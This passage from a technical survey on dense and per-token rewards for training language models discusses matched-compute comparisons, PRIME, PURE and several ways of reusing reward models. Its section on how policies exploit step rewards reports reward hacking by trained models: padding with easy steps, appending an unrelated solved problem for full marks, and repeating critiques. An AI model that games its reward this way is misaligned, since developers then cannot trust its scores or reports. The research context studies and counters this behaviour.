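| Change in expected final score | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| DPO optimum, β = 1 | 0.26 | 0.38 | −0.62 | −0.36 |
| DPO optimum, β = 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.07 | −0.93 | −0.86 |

In every row, the right answer's total is 1 point higher than any wrong answer's, so preferences between complete answers can't distinguish the rules. With β = 0.1, good choices receive almost no reward and mistakes lose nearly a full point, because V* is calculated for a policy that will usually find the right result.

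The method's assumptions determine which of these possibilities it selects. TCRM assumes that a token's credit is the change in the expected score, calculated over continuations like those in the training data. DPO ties the credits to the reference model and β, while ABC relies on attention. T-REG adds the language model's own estimate of which tokens belong in a better answer, and TBPO assumes a preference at every position. Nikulkov also says that methods trained on outcome labels rely on such assumptions, built into the architecture or the loss.

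This freedom doesn't change the best policy for the rewards in the table, but it can change how quickly a policy learns. It also matters a great deal to a developer who wants to know which sentence was wrong.

An expected score can also reward tokens that predict quality without improving it. Suppose a strong model wrote most of the preferred answers and tends to begin with "Short answer:". TCRM should then raise its score at those words, because good text usually follows them in the training data. A weaker policy can copy the opening without getting better at the rest. Sampling continuations from the weaker policy would reveal this, but whole-answer training was meant to avoid those extra samples.

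## Do per-token rewards improve training once their cost is counted?

A dense reward can make each training update more useful, but calculating it takes extra computation. A developer could instead spend that computation on more updates with the ordinary end-of-answer reward. Researchers can compare the two in three ways:

- With equal updates, both policies get the same number of training steps. This measures how much a policy learns from each step and ignores what the step costs.
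- With equal tokens, both runs generate the same amount of text, including any text that serves only to calculate the reward.
- With equal training time, both runs use the same number of GPU hours, which also cover scoring the answers and updating the weights.

These comparisons can rank methods differently. Comparing at equal token counts is least favorable to a reward that needs many sampled continuations. It also misses the extra computation for a reward that needs another network but no extra text, which shows up only in the training time.

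Comparisons of other training methods also depend on whether prompts or sampled answers are held equal. In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) trained small networks to reverse sequences of tokens, with a reward only at the end. On seven-token sequences, PPO got 12.0% wrong and GRPO 14.5% when both saw the same number of prompts. But GRPO samples eight answers to each prompt, and when both methods got the same number of answers, PPO got 38.6% wrong and GRPO 9.6%. PPO did worse with eight times as many answers as in the first comparison, perhaps because its batch size and learning rate also changed, so equal budgets alone don't make a comparison fair.

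### The matched-compute study

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) made all three comparisons in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*. They trained six Qwen and Llama models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters in 1,668 runs, using mathematics problems whose numeric answers a program could check. They preregistered each study's hypotheses and main comparisons, though in internal files rather than a public registry.

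The main dense reward, the Monte Carlo reward, cuts each answer at five fixed positions. The policy writes four continuations from each cut, and the share that reaches the right answer estimates the chance of success from there. Each segment's credit is the change in this estimate across the segment. If three of the four continuations succeed at one cut and only one succeeds at the next, the segment in between gets a credit of −0.5. GRPO then adds these credits to its usual advantage.

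In the first study, on Qwen2.5-1.5B, each run could generate up to 12.25 million tokens. Runs with the Monte Carlo reward used 91% of their tokens on continuations, so they had enough for only 50 updates, compared with 584 for ordinary GRPO. The last column shows how much higher or lower accuracy on held-out problems was with the Monte Carlo reward.

| Held equal | GRPO updates | Monte Carlo updates | Difference |
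|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | 50 | 50 | +1.5 points |
| Training time | about 190 | 50 | −7.8 points |
| Generated tokens | 584 | 50 | −14.3 points |

An update with the Monte Carlo reward used about 12 times as many tokens as an ordinary update but took only about four times as long, because GPUs can generate many continuations at once and the policy never trains on them. Only the comparison at equal tokens was preregistered.

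Fewer continuations make the reward noisier but leave tokens for more updates. A test of this used 12 new random seeds, on which ordinary GRPO made 599 updates.

| Continuations per cut | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens spent on continuations | 70% | 83% | 91% |
| Updates within the token budget | 163 | 92 | 50 |
| Difference at equal updates | +1.4 | +1.8 | +1.0 |
| Difference at equal training time | −2.2 | −5.1 | −7.8 |
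| Difference at equal tokens | −6.8 | −11.2 | −14.9 |

Sampling one continuation per cut gave about the same benefit per update as sampling four, but the benefit still didn't make up for the extra tokens. With four continuations, the Monte Carlo reward also trailed by 8 to 10 points at equal token counts on three Qwen3 models. The team did not test dense rewards on the Llama models.

The answer limit of 380 tokens exaggerated the deficit on Qwen2.5-1.5B. At the start, 73% of the model's answers hit the limit, so GRPO's extra updates could teach it to finish in time. With a limit of 768 tokens, the deficit at equal tokens fell to 6.6 points. Singh and colleagues then gave four dense-reward variants as much training time as ordinary GRPO had needed to use up its token budget. The Monte Carlo reward trailed GRPO by 3.3 points with four continuations and by 1.1 with one, although the second difference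 could be due to chance. A variant that reused each batch for several updates trailed by 1.1 points, and one that also trained on the continuations trailed by 5.2.

A dense reward without continuations came closer to matching GRPO. The team fitted a simple regression that predicts the chance of success from the policy's hidden states, and credited each segment with the change in that prediction. With equal tokens, this version scored 0.4 points below GRPO, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. A second version used the prediction as a baseline, subtracting it from the final reward, and scored 0.7 points above GRPO. But fitting the regression increased training time by almost a quarter, and with equal training time the two versions scored 1.2 and 0.7 points below GRPO, respectively.

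Singh and colleagues also tried to use computation better by choosing prompts that the policy would probably solve about half the time, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong. With the same number of tokens, this raised accuracy by 0.8 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 1.7 points for Qwen3-0.6B, but brought no significant gain for the other four models with the same pool of problems. Doubling ordinary GRPO's initial learning rate brought it within half a point of those gains. A small gain from a dense reward could likewise arise because the baseline's learning rate was too low.

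### Can a gradient test replace a training run?

Training runs are expensive, so researchers sometimes test a dense reward by checking whether its update points in a useful direction. The update has the form

$$u=\sum_g\sum_t c_{g,t}\,\nabla\log\pi(y_{g,t}\,|\,x,y_{g,<t}),\qquad c_{g,t}=A_g+\alpha\,w_{g,t}$$

Here A_g is GRPO's advantage for answer g, w is a token's dense credit, and α is the weight on that credit. With α = 0, the formula is ordinary GRPO, which can only strengthen or weaken whole answers.

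The alignment test first removes the part of the dense update that some weighting of whole answers could also have produced. It then compares the remaining part, d, with the corresponding part, h, of an independent estimate of the gradient of accuracy:

$$\cos(d,h)=\frac{d\cdot h}{\|d\|\,\|h\|}$$

A cosine of 1 means that the two point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The Monte Carlo reward averaged 0.84, which fell to −0.01 when the team shuffled the credits among the tokens of each answer. An implicit reward also scored −0.01.

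The high value is less impressive than it looks, because the reference gradient also comes from sampled continuations, though separate ones. The low value for the implicit reward may not hold for implicit rewards in general, because this one used the log-ratio of the policy itself, which had not been separately trained as a reward model on right and wrong answers.

Alignment also did not predict training results. In a separate study, Singh and colleagues compared the methods after 32 updates, with a higher learning rate and credits that averaged zero over each answer. The Monte Carlo reward was within 3 points of ordinary GRPO at weights of 0.25 to 1, but lost 12.4 points at a weight of 5.

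With the heavy weight, accuracy fell from 25% to 12% even though the direction stayed right, with a cosine between 0.969 and 1.000 at checkpoints during training. A cosine measures only direction, so it can't show that the dense term is too strong. The policy's KL divergence from its starting point was about 30 times that of the runs with low weights, and its choice of tokens became much more random. The team considers the result consistent with overoptimization.

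A second test, gradient efficiency, also takes noise into account:

$$\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}[u\cdot h]\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|u\|^2\big]}$$

where h is now the whole reference gradient. By this measure, the Monte Carlo reward with four continuations was 1.56 times as efficient as GRPO per update but only 0.145 times as efficient per token. The per-token figures correctly ranked the versions with one, two and four continuations. From them the team predicted accuracies of 35.9%, 31.9% and 27.5%, and training reached 34.3%, 29.9% and 26.3%. Errors of one to two points are small beside these deficits, but as large as the gains that developers hope to find with such a test.

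### What applies to preference reward models?

Methods that redistribute a preference score don't need continuations, so the main objection raised in the study doesn't apply to them. ABC and RED add almost no computation, so comparisons at equal updates, tokens or training time are nearly the same. SCAR and S2T-RLHF score many altered versions of each answer, which adds training time but no generated tokens, so comparing them at equal training time is more informative.

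The regression on hidden states is the closest case in the study, because it also predicts the value of unfinished answers without sampling continuations. It roughly broke even on tokens and did slightly worse on time, but the method was simple and a program checked the final answers. The study also used small models and short answers, either of which could make dense rewards seem less useful than they are. Chan and colleagues, for example, found dense rewards more useful for longer film reviews.

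Other differences favor the Monte Carlo reward. It measures how often the policy succeeds, while an ordinary preference reward model scores unfinished answers with close to chance accuracy. Dense rewards from a preference model could therefore guide training less well. Giving them too much weight is probably also riskier, since even the well-aligned Monte Carlo reward did damage at a high weight.

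### PRIME and other positive results

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence for dense rewards. Its method, PRIME, trains an implicit reward model alongside a 7-billion-parameter policy. A program marks each of the policy's answers right or wrong, and the reward model learns from these marks. Its token log-ratios then serve as rewards in addition to the one for the final answer. PRIME needs no step labels or continuations.

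The paper's headline gain of 15.1% is over the fine-tuned model from which training started, so it includes any gain that ordinary reinforcement learning would have produced. The fairer comparison is with RLOO trained only on final answers. PRIME reached the same reward on the training problems in 40% as many steps. Each step took 680 seconds instead of 531, mainly because the reward model also had to be updated. Cui and colleagues describe this as 24% more time, but their figures give 28%. PRIME still needed only about half the total time (0.4 × 1.28 = 0.51). It generated about the same amount of text per step, so its advantage over RLOO holds for all three budgets.

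The evidence on test problems is less complete because it compares the methods at equal steps rather than equal training time. PRIME was ahead of RLOO by 3.7% in a run of 800 steps, and by about 4.4% with 16 answers per prompt instead of four. RLOO could have run for about 1,025 steps in the time PRIME took for 800. The paper also reports a 6.9% higher final training reward for PRIME, but gives the run lengths as 240 steps for RLOO and 592 for PRIME, so it is unclear whether that comparison used equal steps.

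It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from token-level credit. In one experiment, Cui and colleagues used the implicit model either as a value function or as a reward. If r_o is the reward for the final answer, v_t the sum of the log-ratios before token t, and r(y) their sum over the whole answer, the two advantages are

$$A_t^{\text{value}}=r_o-v_t,\qquad A_t^{\text{reward}}=r_o+r(y)-v_t$$

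The reward version did much better. The two versions differ only by r(y), the model's score for the whole answer, which is the same for every token in that answer. Both divide credit within an answer in the same way, so the improvement came from adding the whole-answer score.

A frozen implicit reward model became less accurate during training, while models updated on the policy's new answers became more accurate. Starting the reward model from a copy of the policy's initial model worked better than starting from a reward model trained on 500,000 additional examples.

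Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) report in *Stop Summation* that training with a process reward model can match the results of training with checked final answers in 30% of the training steps. Their method, PURE, needs no continuations, but it relies on PRM800K, a large dataset of human-labeled reasoning steps. The 30% figure doesn't include the labeling or the compute needed to run the reward model.

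*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports training a small model on school mathematics. Accuracy rose from 33.1% to 63.7% with step rewards only and to 53.8% with final-answer rewards only. A mixture with 90% of the weight on steps reached 61.1%, but one with 10% reached only 49.3%, which is lower than with final-answer rewards only. That pattern is hard to explain if step rewards simply add useful information. The figures compare final accuracy, not accuracy per token or per hour.

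VinePPO replaces PPO's value network with the average result of continuations sampled from the current policy, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). Singh and colleagues report that the original VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy up to three times faster and outperformed GRPO and RLOO. The original used nine continuations at every reasoning step and models already fine-tuned on the task. Singh and colleagues' own variant copied only parts of this setup, so its small deficit does not contradict the original result.

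### How policies exploit step rewards

With step rewards, a policy can also raise its score by changing the number of steps. Suppose a process reward model scores the three steps of a wrong solution at 0.9, 0.8 and −0.6. The policy can raise its total score by adding five easy steps that each score 0.9, without correcting the mistake.

| Rule for the total | Original solution | With five easy steps |
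|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.1 | 5.6 |
| Average | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Minimum | −0.6 | −0.6 |

Cheng and colleagues found that training on the sum collapsed almost immediately. In one of their examples, the solution begins with three planning steps, which score well, followed by six calculation steps that contain mistakes. Training on the sum made the planning more likely and the wrong calculations less likely, so the policy learned to plan without solving the problem.

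PURE uses the minimum instead, so a solution is worth only as much as its worst step. It does this by multiplying each step's reward by a weight that is larger for lower rewards:

$$r_i^*=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\;r_i$$

The sum of these new rewards approaches the minimum as the temperature T approaches zero, so T has to be low for this to work. In the example above, adding the five easy steps leaves the total at −0.60 when T = 0.1, but raises it from −0.14 to 0.31 when T = 1.

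The minimum removes the incentive to add steps, but Cheng and colleagues also saw policies exploit the reward by writing only one step or none. Using checked final answers for 10% of the problems reduced exploitation further and produced their best model, which averaged 53.3% across five mathematics tests. Rentschler and Roberts likewise found that giving a judge 10% of the correct answers kept training stable. Checked answers could also be exploited, and training could collapse within five updates when the checking program wrongly accepted long, repetitive solutions.

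*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) had already reported the problem of repetition and proposed two remedies. "Clip" gives most steps a reward of zero and penalizes only those with low scores, so extra steps can't increase the total reward. "Delta" replaces each step's reward with the difference between the rewards of neighboring steps, so the total no longer grows with the number of steps.

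Averaging step rewards can fail in the same way as summing them. In *ScalePRM* (2025), the average step score made up 40% of the reward and a verdict on the whole solution made up the other 60%. The number of steps rose steadily with the reward. The paper also describes an exploit that doesn't depend on step rewards. After failing to solve a problem, the policy added a different problem with a correct solution, and the reward model gave the whole text full marks. Some runs reached a perfect training reward this way within 50 to 100 updates. To prevent this, the team required exactly one final answer with nothing after it.

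*Cliff* (2026) gives credit for the reasoning before the first mistake and works out when making that part longer would pay. Let A be the advantage per token of a correct answer, λ the share of it that tokens before a mistake receive, and b an amount subtracted from every token. A wrong answer with L tokens before its mistake then earns

$$L\,(\lambda A-b)$$

Correct answers are about 30% of the maximum length, so a λ below 0.3 ensures that even the longest wrong answer earns less reward than a typical correct one. But with λ = 0.2, A = 1 and b = 0.05, each extra token before the mistake still adds 0.15 to the reward. Extra tokens never raise the reward only if λA is at most b, which requires a very small λ. The main experiments set λ to zero. A higher λ need not cause problems if the extra tokens are real progress, according to the paper, but training then depends on a judge that can tell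 progress from padding.

The same problem can arise when developers train a reward model to write critiques. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) rewarded a generative reward model for matching points made by human critics. The first version of this reward counted how many of those points the model covered, so the model wrote far too many critiques. The next version also penalized irrelevant critiques, but late in training the model began repeating identical ones. Its reward for the critiques rose while its reward for the final judgment fell. The researchers then instructed the language model that compared the critiques to check for repeated arguments first.

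## What else can a trained preference model be used for?

Developers often reuse a reward model, or a model trained with DPO, outside the training run for which they built it.

| Use | What it takes from the model |
|---|---|
| Filtering and labeling new answers | Scores for complete answers |
| Guided decoding | Scores or predictions for unfinished answers |
| Starting PPO's value function | The weights |
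| Aligning a policy in another language | Scores for text in that language |
| Labeling a DPO model's own answers | The log-ratio of each whole answer |
| Distillation into another policy | The log-ratio of each token |

### Filtering and labeling new answers

A developer can use a preference model to filter training data by having a policy write several answers to each prompt and fine-tuning it on the highest-scoring ones. The developer can also use the model to label data, by pairing a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one and training on the pair with DPO. Both methods should compare answers to the same prompt, because scores contain an arbitrary constant for each prompt. Filtering is fairly mild optimization, since a policy fine-tuned on the best of 16 answers learns to imitate best-of-16 sampling, which has a KL divergence of only about 1.8 nats from the original policy.

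The labels can be much less accurate than the reward model's own test results suggest. Nikulkov trained standard reward models on three preference datasets and tested each model on held-out pairs from all three.

| Test pairs | Trained on Helpful-Harmless | Trained on Skywork | Trained on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-Harmless | 72.2% | 61.9% | 58.1% |
| Skywork | 74.0% | 92.6% | 82.6% |
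| UltraFeedback | 71.1% | 71.7% | 81.1% |

A reward model trained on another dataset was 9 to 19 points less accurate than one trained on the same kind of pairs as the test set. Part of the difference may come from annotators with different tastes. Whatever the cause, the lower accuracy is a problem for a developer who wants labels that match one group's preferences.

Accuracy on a policy's own answers can be lower still. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, a reward model trained on public data ranked only 58.7% of such pairs correctly, so about 413 of every 1,000 labels would be wrong. Keeping only the pairs with large score gaps may help. Suppose the model ranks 70% of the 400 pairs with the largest gaps correctly and does little better than chance on the other 600. Discarding those 600 leaves 120 wrong labels among 400. But if the gaps are large because one answer is much longer, training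 on the remaining wrong labels would push the policy toward longer answers.

### Guided decoding

Best-of-n needs complete answers before it can choose. Guided decoding changes the probability of each token while the language model is writing, without changing its weights:

$$\pi_{\text{dec}}(a|s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(a|s)\,\exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\beta\big)$$

Q(s,a) is the expected final reward after adding token a to the text s. Suppose the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, and their expected rewards are 1 and 2. With β = 1, guided decoding picks the second token 64% of the time.

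Q is hard to estimate. Alignment as Reward-Guided Search (ARGS) estimates it by adding a candidate token to the text and scoring the result with the reward model. This needs no further training, but standard reward models score unfinished answers poorly. Controlled Decoding instead samples complete answers from the base model, scores them, and trains a small network to predict the final score from the hidden state of an unfinished answer.

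*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) argues that both methods should use a modified reward. In its example, a model answers a political question with a left-leaning reply 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values these replies at 1 and 2. With β = 1, using those values as rewards raises the share of neutral replies to only 23%, which gives the user an average value of 1.23. Rewards of 0 and 3 raise the share to 69% and the average value to 1.69.

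They treat the choice of reward as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. The developer chooses a reward between 0 and a limit B for each answer, and the language model responds with the exact solution of the KL-regularized objective. The developer does best by giving B to every answer whose true value is above a threshold and 0 to every answer below it. The threshold equals the average value of the resulting answers, which is 1.69 in the example.

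This follows from how the solution reweights answers. The reward can multiply an answer's weight by anything from 1 to exp(B/β), and a larger weight raises the average only if the answer is better than average. In practice, the method estimates the threshold m from ten sampled answers to each prompt and uses a smoother version of the reward:

$$\tilde r(x,y)=B\,\sigma\big(\alpha\,(r(x,y)-m(x))\big)$$

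where α sets how sharp the threshold is.

The example could be misleading, because keeping the original rewards and lowering β to 1/3 would produce the same policy. More generally, the standard solution already has the highest expected reward possible for its KL divergence. If the original scores are correct and the model reaches the exact solution, a modified reward can therefore raise the expected reward only by moving the model further from its starting point. Neither condition holds in practice, so the method could still help by limiting the influence of inflated scores.

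Wang and colleagues tuned the strength of the unmodified methods before the comparison. The table shows the average score from the reward model that guided the decoding. The Qwen and Llama rows use different reward models, so their scores are not comparable.

| Model and prompts | No guidance | ARGS | ARGS, modified reward | Controlled Decoding | Controlled Decoding, modified reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
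| Qwen3 8B, assistant dialogue | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.33 | 3.09 | 3.23 |
| Qwen3 8B, Reddit questions | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.40 | 3.10 | 3.37 |
| Llama 3 8B, assistant dialogue | −0.24 | 1.87 | 2.04 | no gain | not reported |
| Llama 3 8B, Reddit questions | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.29 | no gain | not reported |

Most of the improvement in the ARGS columns comes from guided decoding itself, and the modified reward adds a little more. GPT-4 rated answers produced with the modified reward as equal to or better than those from the unmodified methods in 66.8% of comparisons. That figure includes ties, so two equally good methods would also score above 50%. ARGS took about 14 seconds per prompt, and calculating the modified reward for a 128-token answer took about 0.03 seconds of that.

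### Starting PPO's value function

A value function and a reward model both turn text into a number, so developers commonly initialize the value function with the reward model's weights. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) recommends this because it improves the first updates and reduces the policy's drift. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) found that initializing from the reward model or from the supervised fine-tuned model led to similar final results, and that the choice affected only numerical stability early in training.

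Starting this way can ruin training when the model's reasoning is long. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics, with rewards from a program that checked the answers. Under ordinary PPO, the answers quickly became shorter and accuracy fell.

This happened because the reward model tends to give low scores to unfinished answers. Its scores rise as the answer gets longer, so almost every token appears to improve the expected result. PPO calculates a token's advantage by adding up these improvements from that token onward, multiplying each later one by another factor of λ, usually 0.95. If the estimated result rises by 0.01 per token, a token near the start of a long answer gets an advantage of about 0.20, while one with ten steps left gets 0.08. Both are positive even when the answer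 turned out no better than expected, and the larger advantage for early tokens pushes the policy towards shorter answers. RED's prefix differences give PPO the same initial estimate, so they could cause the same problem in long answers.

Yuan and colleagues first train the value function alone, on answers from a fixed policy and the rewards those answers received. They also use λ = 1 for the value function's targets and keep a lower λ for the policy. With λ = 0.95, a reward at the end of a 1,000-token answer has almost no direct effect on the targets for the first tokens. The table shows accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

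| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5.6% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |
| PPO with a pretrained value function | 29.4% |
| PPO with a pretrained value function and separate λ values | 41.9% |

Pretraining may not explain all of the rise from 5.6% to 29.4%. The third row has the same AIME result as a run with λ = 1 for both networks, so λ was probably changed there as well. The length of pretraining also mattered. After 100 steps of policy training, accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150.

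The paper's claim that any value function leaves PPO's policy update unbiased is true only when λ is 1. In that case, the value estimate for the text before a token serves only as a baseline. With a lower λ, the advantage also includes value estimates for later text, which depend on the token the policy chose.

This may explain why Nikulkov got a different result with answers of up to 1,024 tokens and λ = 1. Freezing the policy for the first 25 steps while training only the value function produced a worse policy than training both from the start, because the policy learned nothing from those steps. Pretraining the value function therefore seems most useful when answers are long and λ is below 1. A reward model trained to score unfinished answers, such as TCRM, can give the value function a good starting point without this extra stage.

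### Scoring answers in another language

Preference data is scarce in most languages. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on human ratings in one language and used them to align policies in another. They tested this on summarization in six languages and chat in three. The reward models started from multilingual language models, and the policies had already learned from good examples in the target language.

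Human judges preferred the aligned policy's answers to those of the starting policy in more than 70% of comparisons for the best language pairs. They judged only 100 or 250 examples per pair, so the exact figures are uncertain. For summaries, Google's PaLM 2 rated the best-of-n answer higher 58.8% of the time with direct transfer, across all 30 pairs of different languages. Machine-translating the ratings and training a new reward model in the target language gave 57.5%. Direct transfer also requires less training, since one reward model can serve several languages.

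A reward model trained on another language sometimes worked better than one trained on the same language as the policy. Wu and colleagues suggest that each reward model learns to favor certain words, which a policy writing in another language rarely uses and therefore can't exploit. They found that word counts alone explained 65% of the variation in scores when a reward model scored its own language and 63% when it scored another. The difference fits this explanation but is too small to confirm it.

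English was most often the best source language. These results are better than expected from LeVine and colleagues' test with machine-translated answers, perhaps because LeVine's team used a small reward model trained for English. The type of reward model probably matters too, since Razin and colleagues later found that models with a scalar head performed better on translated answers than implicit reward models did.

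Transfer to another language works less well when the policy has no fine-tuning examples in that language. Fine-tuning the policy on translated examples instead made best-of-n results much worse, largely because the examples covered different kinds of text, such as how-to guides instead of news. Results usually dropped less with reinforcement learning, because it can change what the policy writes instead of only choosing among its answers.

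### Labeling a DPO model's own answers

A DPO-trained model can label its own new answers. It writes several answers to a prompt, and the developer calculates the implicit reward of each. A high-reward answer and a low-reward answer then form a preference pair for another round of DPO. This requires the reference model but no separate reward model.

The labels contain no new outside information about which answers are better. Let π₁ be the policy after the first round, and suppose its implicit rewards determine the label probabilities in the second. If π₁ is also the new reference model, the best policy for the second round is

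$$\pi_2(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_1(y|x)\cdot\frac{\pi_1(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

If the original reference model gives two answers a probability of 50% each and the first round changes this to 73% and 27%, the second changes it to 88% and 12%. This is an improvement only if the first answer is better. Otherwise, the second round strengthens the first round's mistake. If the second round kept the original reference model, the ideal policy would stay at 73% and 27%.

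Training on the new pairs can still improve the model in practice, perhaps because they help it apply its preferences more consistently. But the gain was small in Lin and colleagues' experiment, and labels from a separate reward model worked better.

### Distilling token rewards into a policy

A model's token log-ratios can also train another policy, a process called distillation. The model that provides them is the teacher, and the policy that learns from them is the student. Chen, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, ask what this can achieve if both start from the same weights and use the same data, so that the teacher has no advantage in size or knowledge. Their main method has three steps:

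1. The starting policy writes 16 answers to each of 1,000 mathematics problems, and a program marks them right or wrong.
2. A copy of the policy trains on these answers for many more updates than usual. It uses the loss for implicit process reward models, with the log-ratio of the whole answer as its score. This copy becomes the teacher.
3. The student starts again from the original weights. Each token in the same answers gets a credit of log(π_teacher/π_start), and the student trains on these credits with PPO's clipped update, usually for 32 steps or fewer.

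| Starting model | Before training | GRPO on the same answers | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 68.5 | 69.0 | 72.9 | 73.3 |
| Nanbeige4 3B | 72.5 | 73.6 | 76.7 | 77.7 |

The scores are averages over five mathematics tests. Most of the gain already appears in the teacher, so it comes from using the data more fully. The main benefit of distillation is similar accuracy with less KL divergence from the starting policy.

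The student sometimes beat the teacher, but this could mean that the teacher had stopped improving too early. On one test, a teacher trained with β = 0.01 scored 61.0 and its student scored 65.1. A teacher trained with β = 0.001 scored 67.6, and its student did no better. Chen and colleagues also used this test to choose training settings, which probably makes its scores somewhat too high.

The lower KL divergence helped over several rounds. Three rounds with distillation raised Qwen3 4B's average on three tests from 67.9 to 76.4. When the researchers skipped distillation and continued directly from a teacher, one run rose only from 73.8 to 74.0 in its second round and another fell from 70.6 to 68.4.

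Even a teacher that has become bad at mathematics can provide useful credits. In one version, the researchers trained the teacher to give every token a probability near 1 in right answers and near 0 in wrong ones. The Qwen3 teacher's average mathematics score fell to 36.4, but comparing its token probabilities with those of an earlier checkpoint from the same run still gave credits that improved the student from 68.5 to 71.1. This agrees with the Hamiltonian cycle experiment, in which a model learned to recognize right answers that it couldn't write.

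### When the tokenizers differ

Scores for whole answers can transfer between any two models, because the second model can split the text into its own tokens. Credits for individual tokens are harder to transfer, because two models may split the same text differently. For example, one model might split "unbelievable" into "un" and "believable", while another splits it into "unbel", "iev" and "able". If the first model gives its two tokens credits of −0.2 and 0.9, there is no correct way to divide them among the other model's three tokens.

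*CTPD* (Nguyen, Phi and colleagues, 2026) solves this by comparing character positions in the original text. It groups tokens into aligned spans, which start and end at the same characters in both models. The two versions of "unbelievable" share only the beginning and end of the word, so the whole word becomes one span with a total credit of 0.7. This loses any detail within the span. The same idea would let ABC work when the reward model and policy use different tokenizers, though the paper does not test this.

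CTPD uses the spans to train a small student with help from a larger teacher:

1. It trains one copy of the teacher with ordinary DPO and another with the preference labels reversed.
2. For each span, it calculates the log-ratio between these copies, limits it to the range from −0.5 to 1.5, and turns it into a weight. In a preferred answer, a span that the ordinary copy finds much more likely can count up to 4.5 times as much as a neutral one. In a rejected answer, the same span counts for less.
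3. The student trains on the weighted spans with a DPO loss that uses the teacher as the reference model.

With the teacher as the reference, the exact DPO solution would be the teacher's distribution adjusted towards the preferred answers, so training also encourages the student to imitate the teacher. The table shows average scores on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 1B |
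|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 64.54 | 41.35 |
| DPO | 65.64 | 41.68 |
| TIS-DPO, which weights single tokens | 66.16 | 42.60 |
| Best competing cross-tokenizer method | 64.58 | 41.40 |
| CTPD | 67.42 | 43.26 |

With the 8-billion-parameter student, the average fell to 65.27 when the student's own model was the reference and to 65.88 when student models supplied the weights. Both averages are below TIS-DPO's, so the gain depends on a stronger teacher in both roles. Nguyen and colleagues did not test how often people prefer the student's answers, so the results provide little evidence about whether it learned the teacher's preferences.

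### Reuse with newer and stronger policies

In each round of distillation in their experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a new teacher from the current policy. Comparing the rounds gives some idea of how the benefit changes as a policy improves.

| Round | Policy before the round | New teacher | Teacher's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | 73.8 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 71.1 | 75.6 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 73.6 | 77.2 | 3.6 |
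| 4 | 76.4 | 77.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 79.3 | 79.4 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 79.9 | 80.2 | 0.3 |

By the fifth round, the ordinary teacher was hardly better than the policy. The researchers kept improving the student a little by switching to other signals, including the weak teacher's. Part of the decline may be because the tests leave less room for improvement at higher scores.

These figures don't measure how quickly a fixed reward model becomes outdated, because each teacher was new. A fixed model would probably do worse, like the frozen reward model that lost accuracy in the PRIME experiments. To measure this directly, researchers would test one frozen reward model on pairs of answers from a series of stronger policies, with new human labels for each policy's pairs. They would also need to compare it with a reward model trained on each policy's answers, since stronger policies may write answers that are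 harder to tell apart.

How easily developers can remove an outdated reward model's errors depends on how they use it. With guided decoding, they can replace the reward model, and its errors disappear from the next answer. Filtering, labeling and distillation train the errors into a policy's weights, and the labels may also end up in datasets that other developers use. A new reward model trained on those labels would tend to repeat the old one's mistakes, so it would be bad at detecting them.

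Before reusing a preference model, developers can have people compare a few hundred pairs of answers from the new policy and check how often the model agrees with them. With 400 pairs, the margin of error on the model's accuracy is about 5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a model that ranks 75% of the new pairs correctly from one that ranks 59% correctly.
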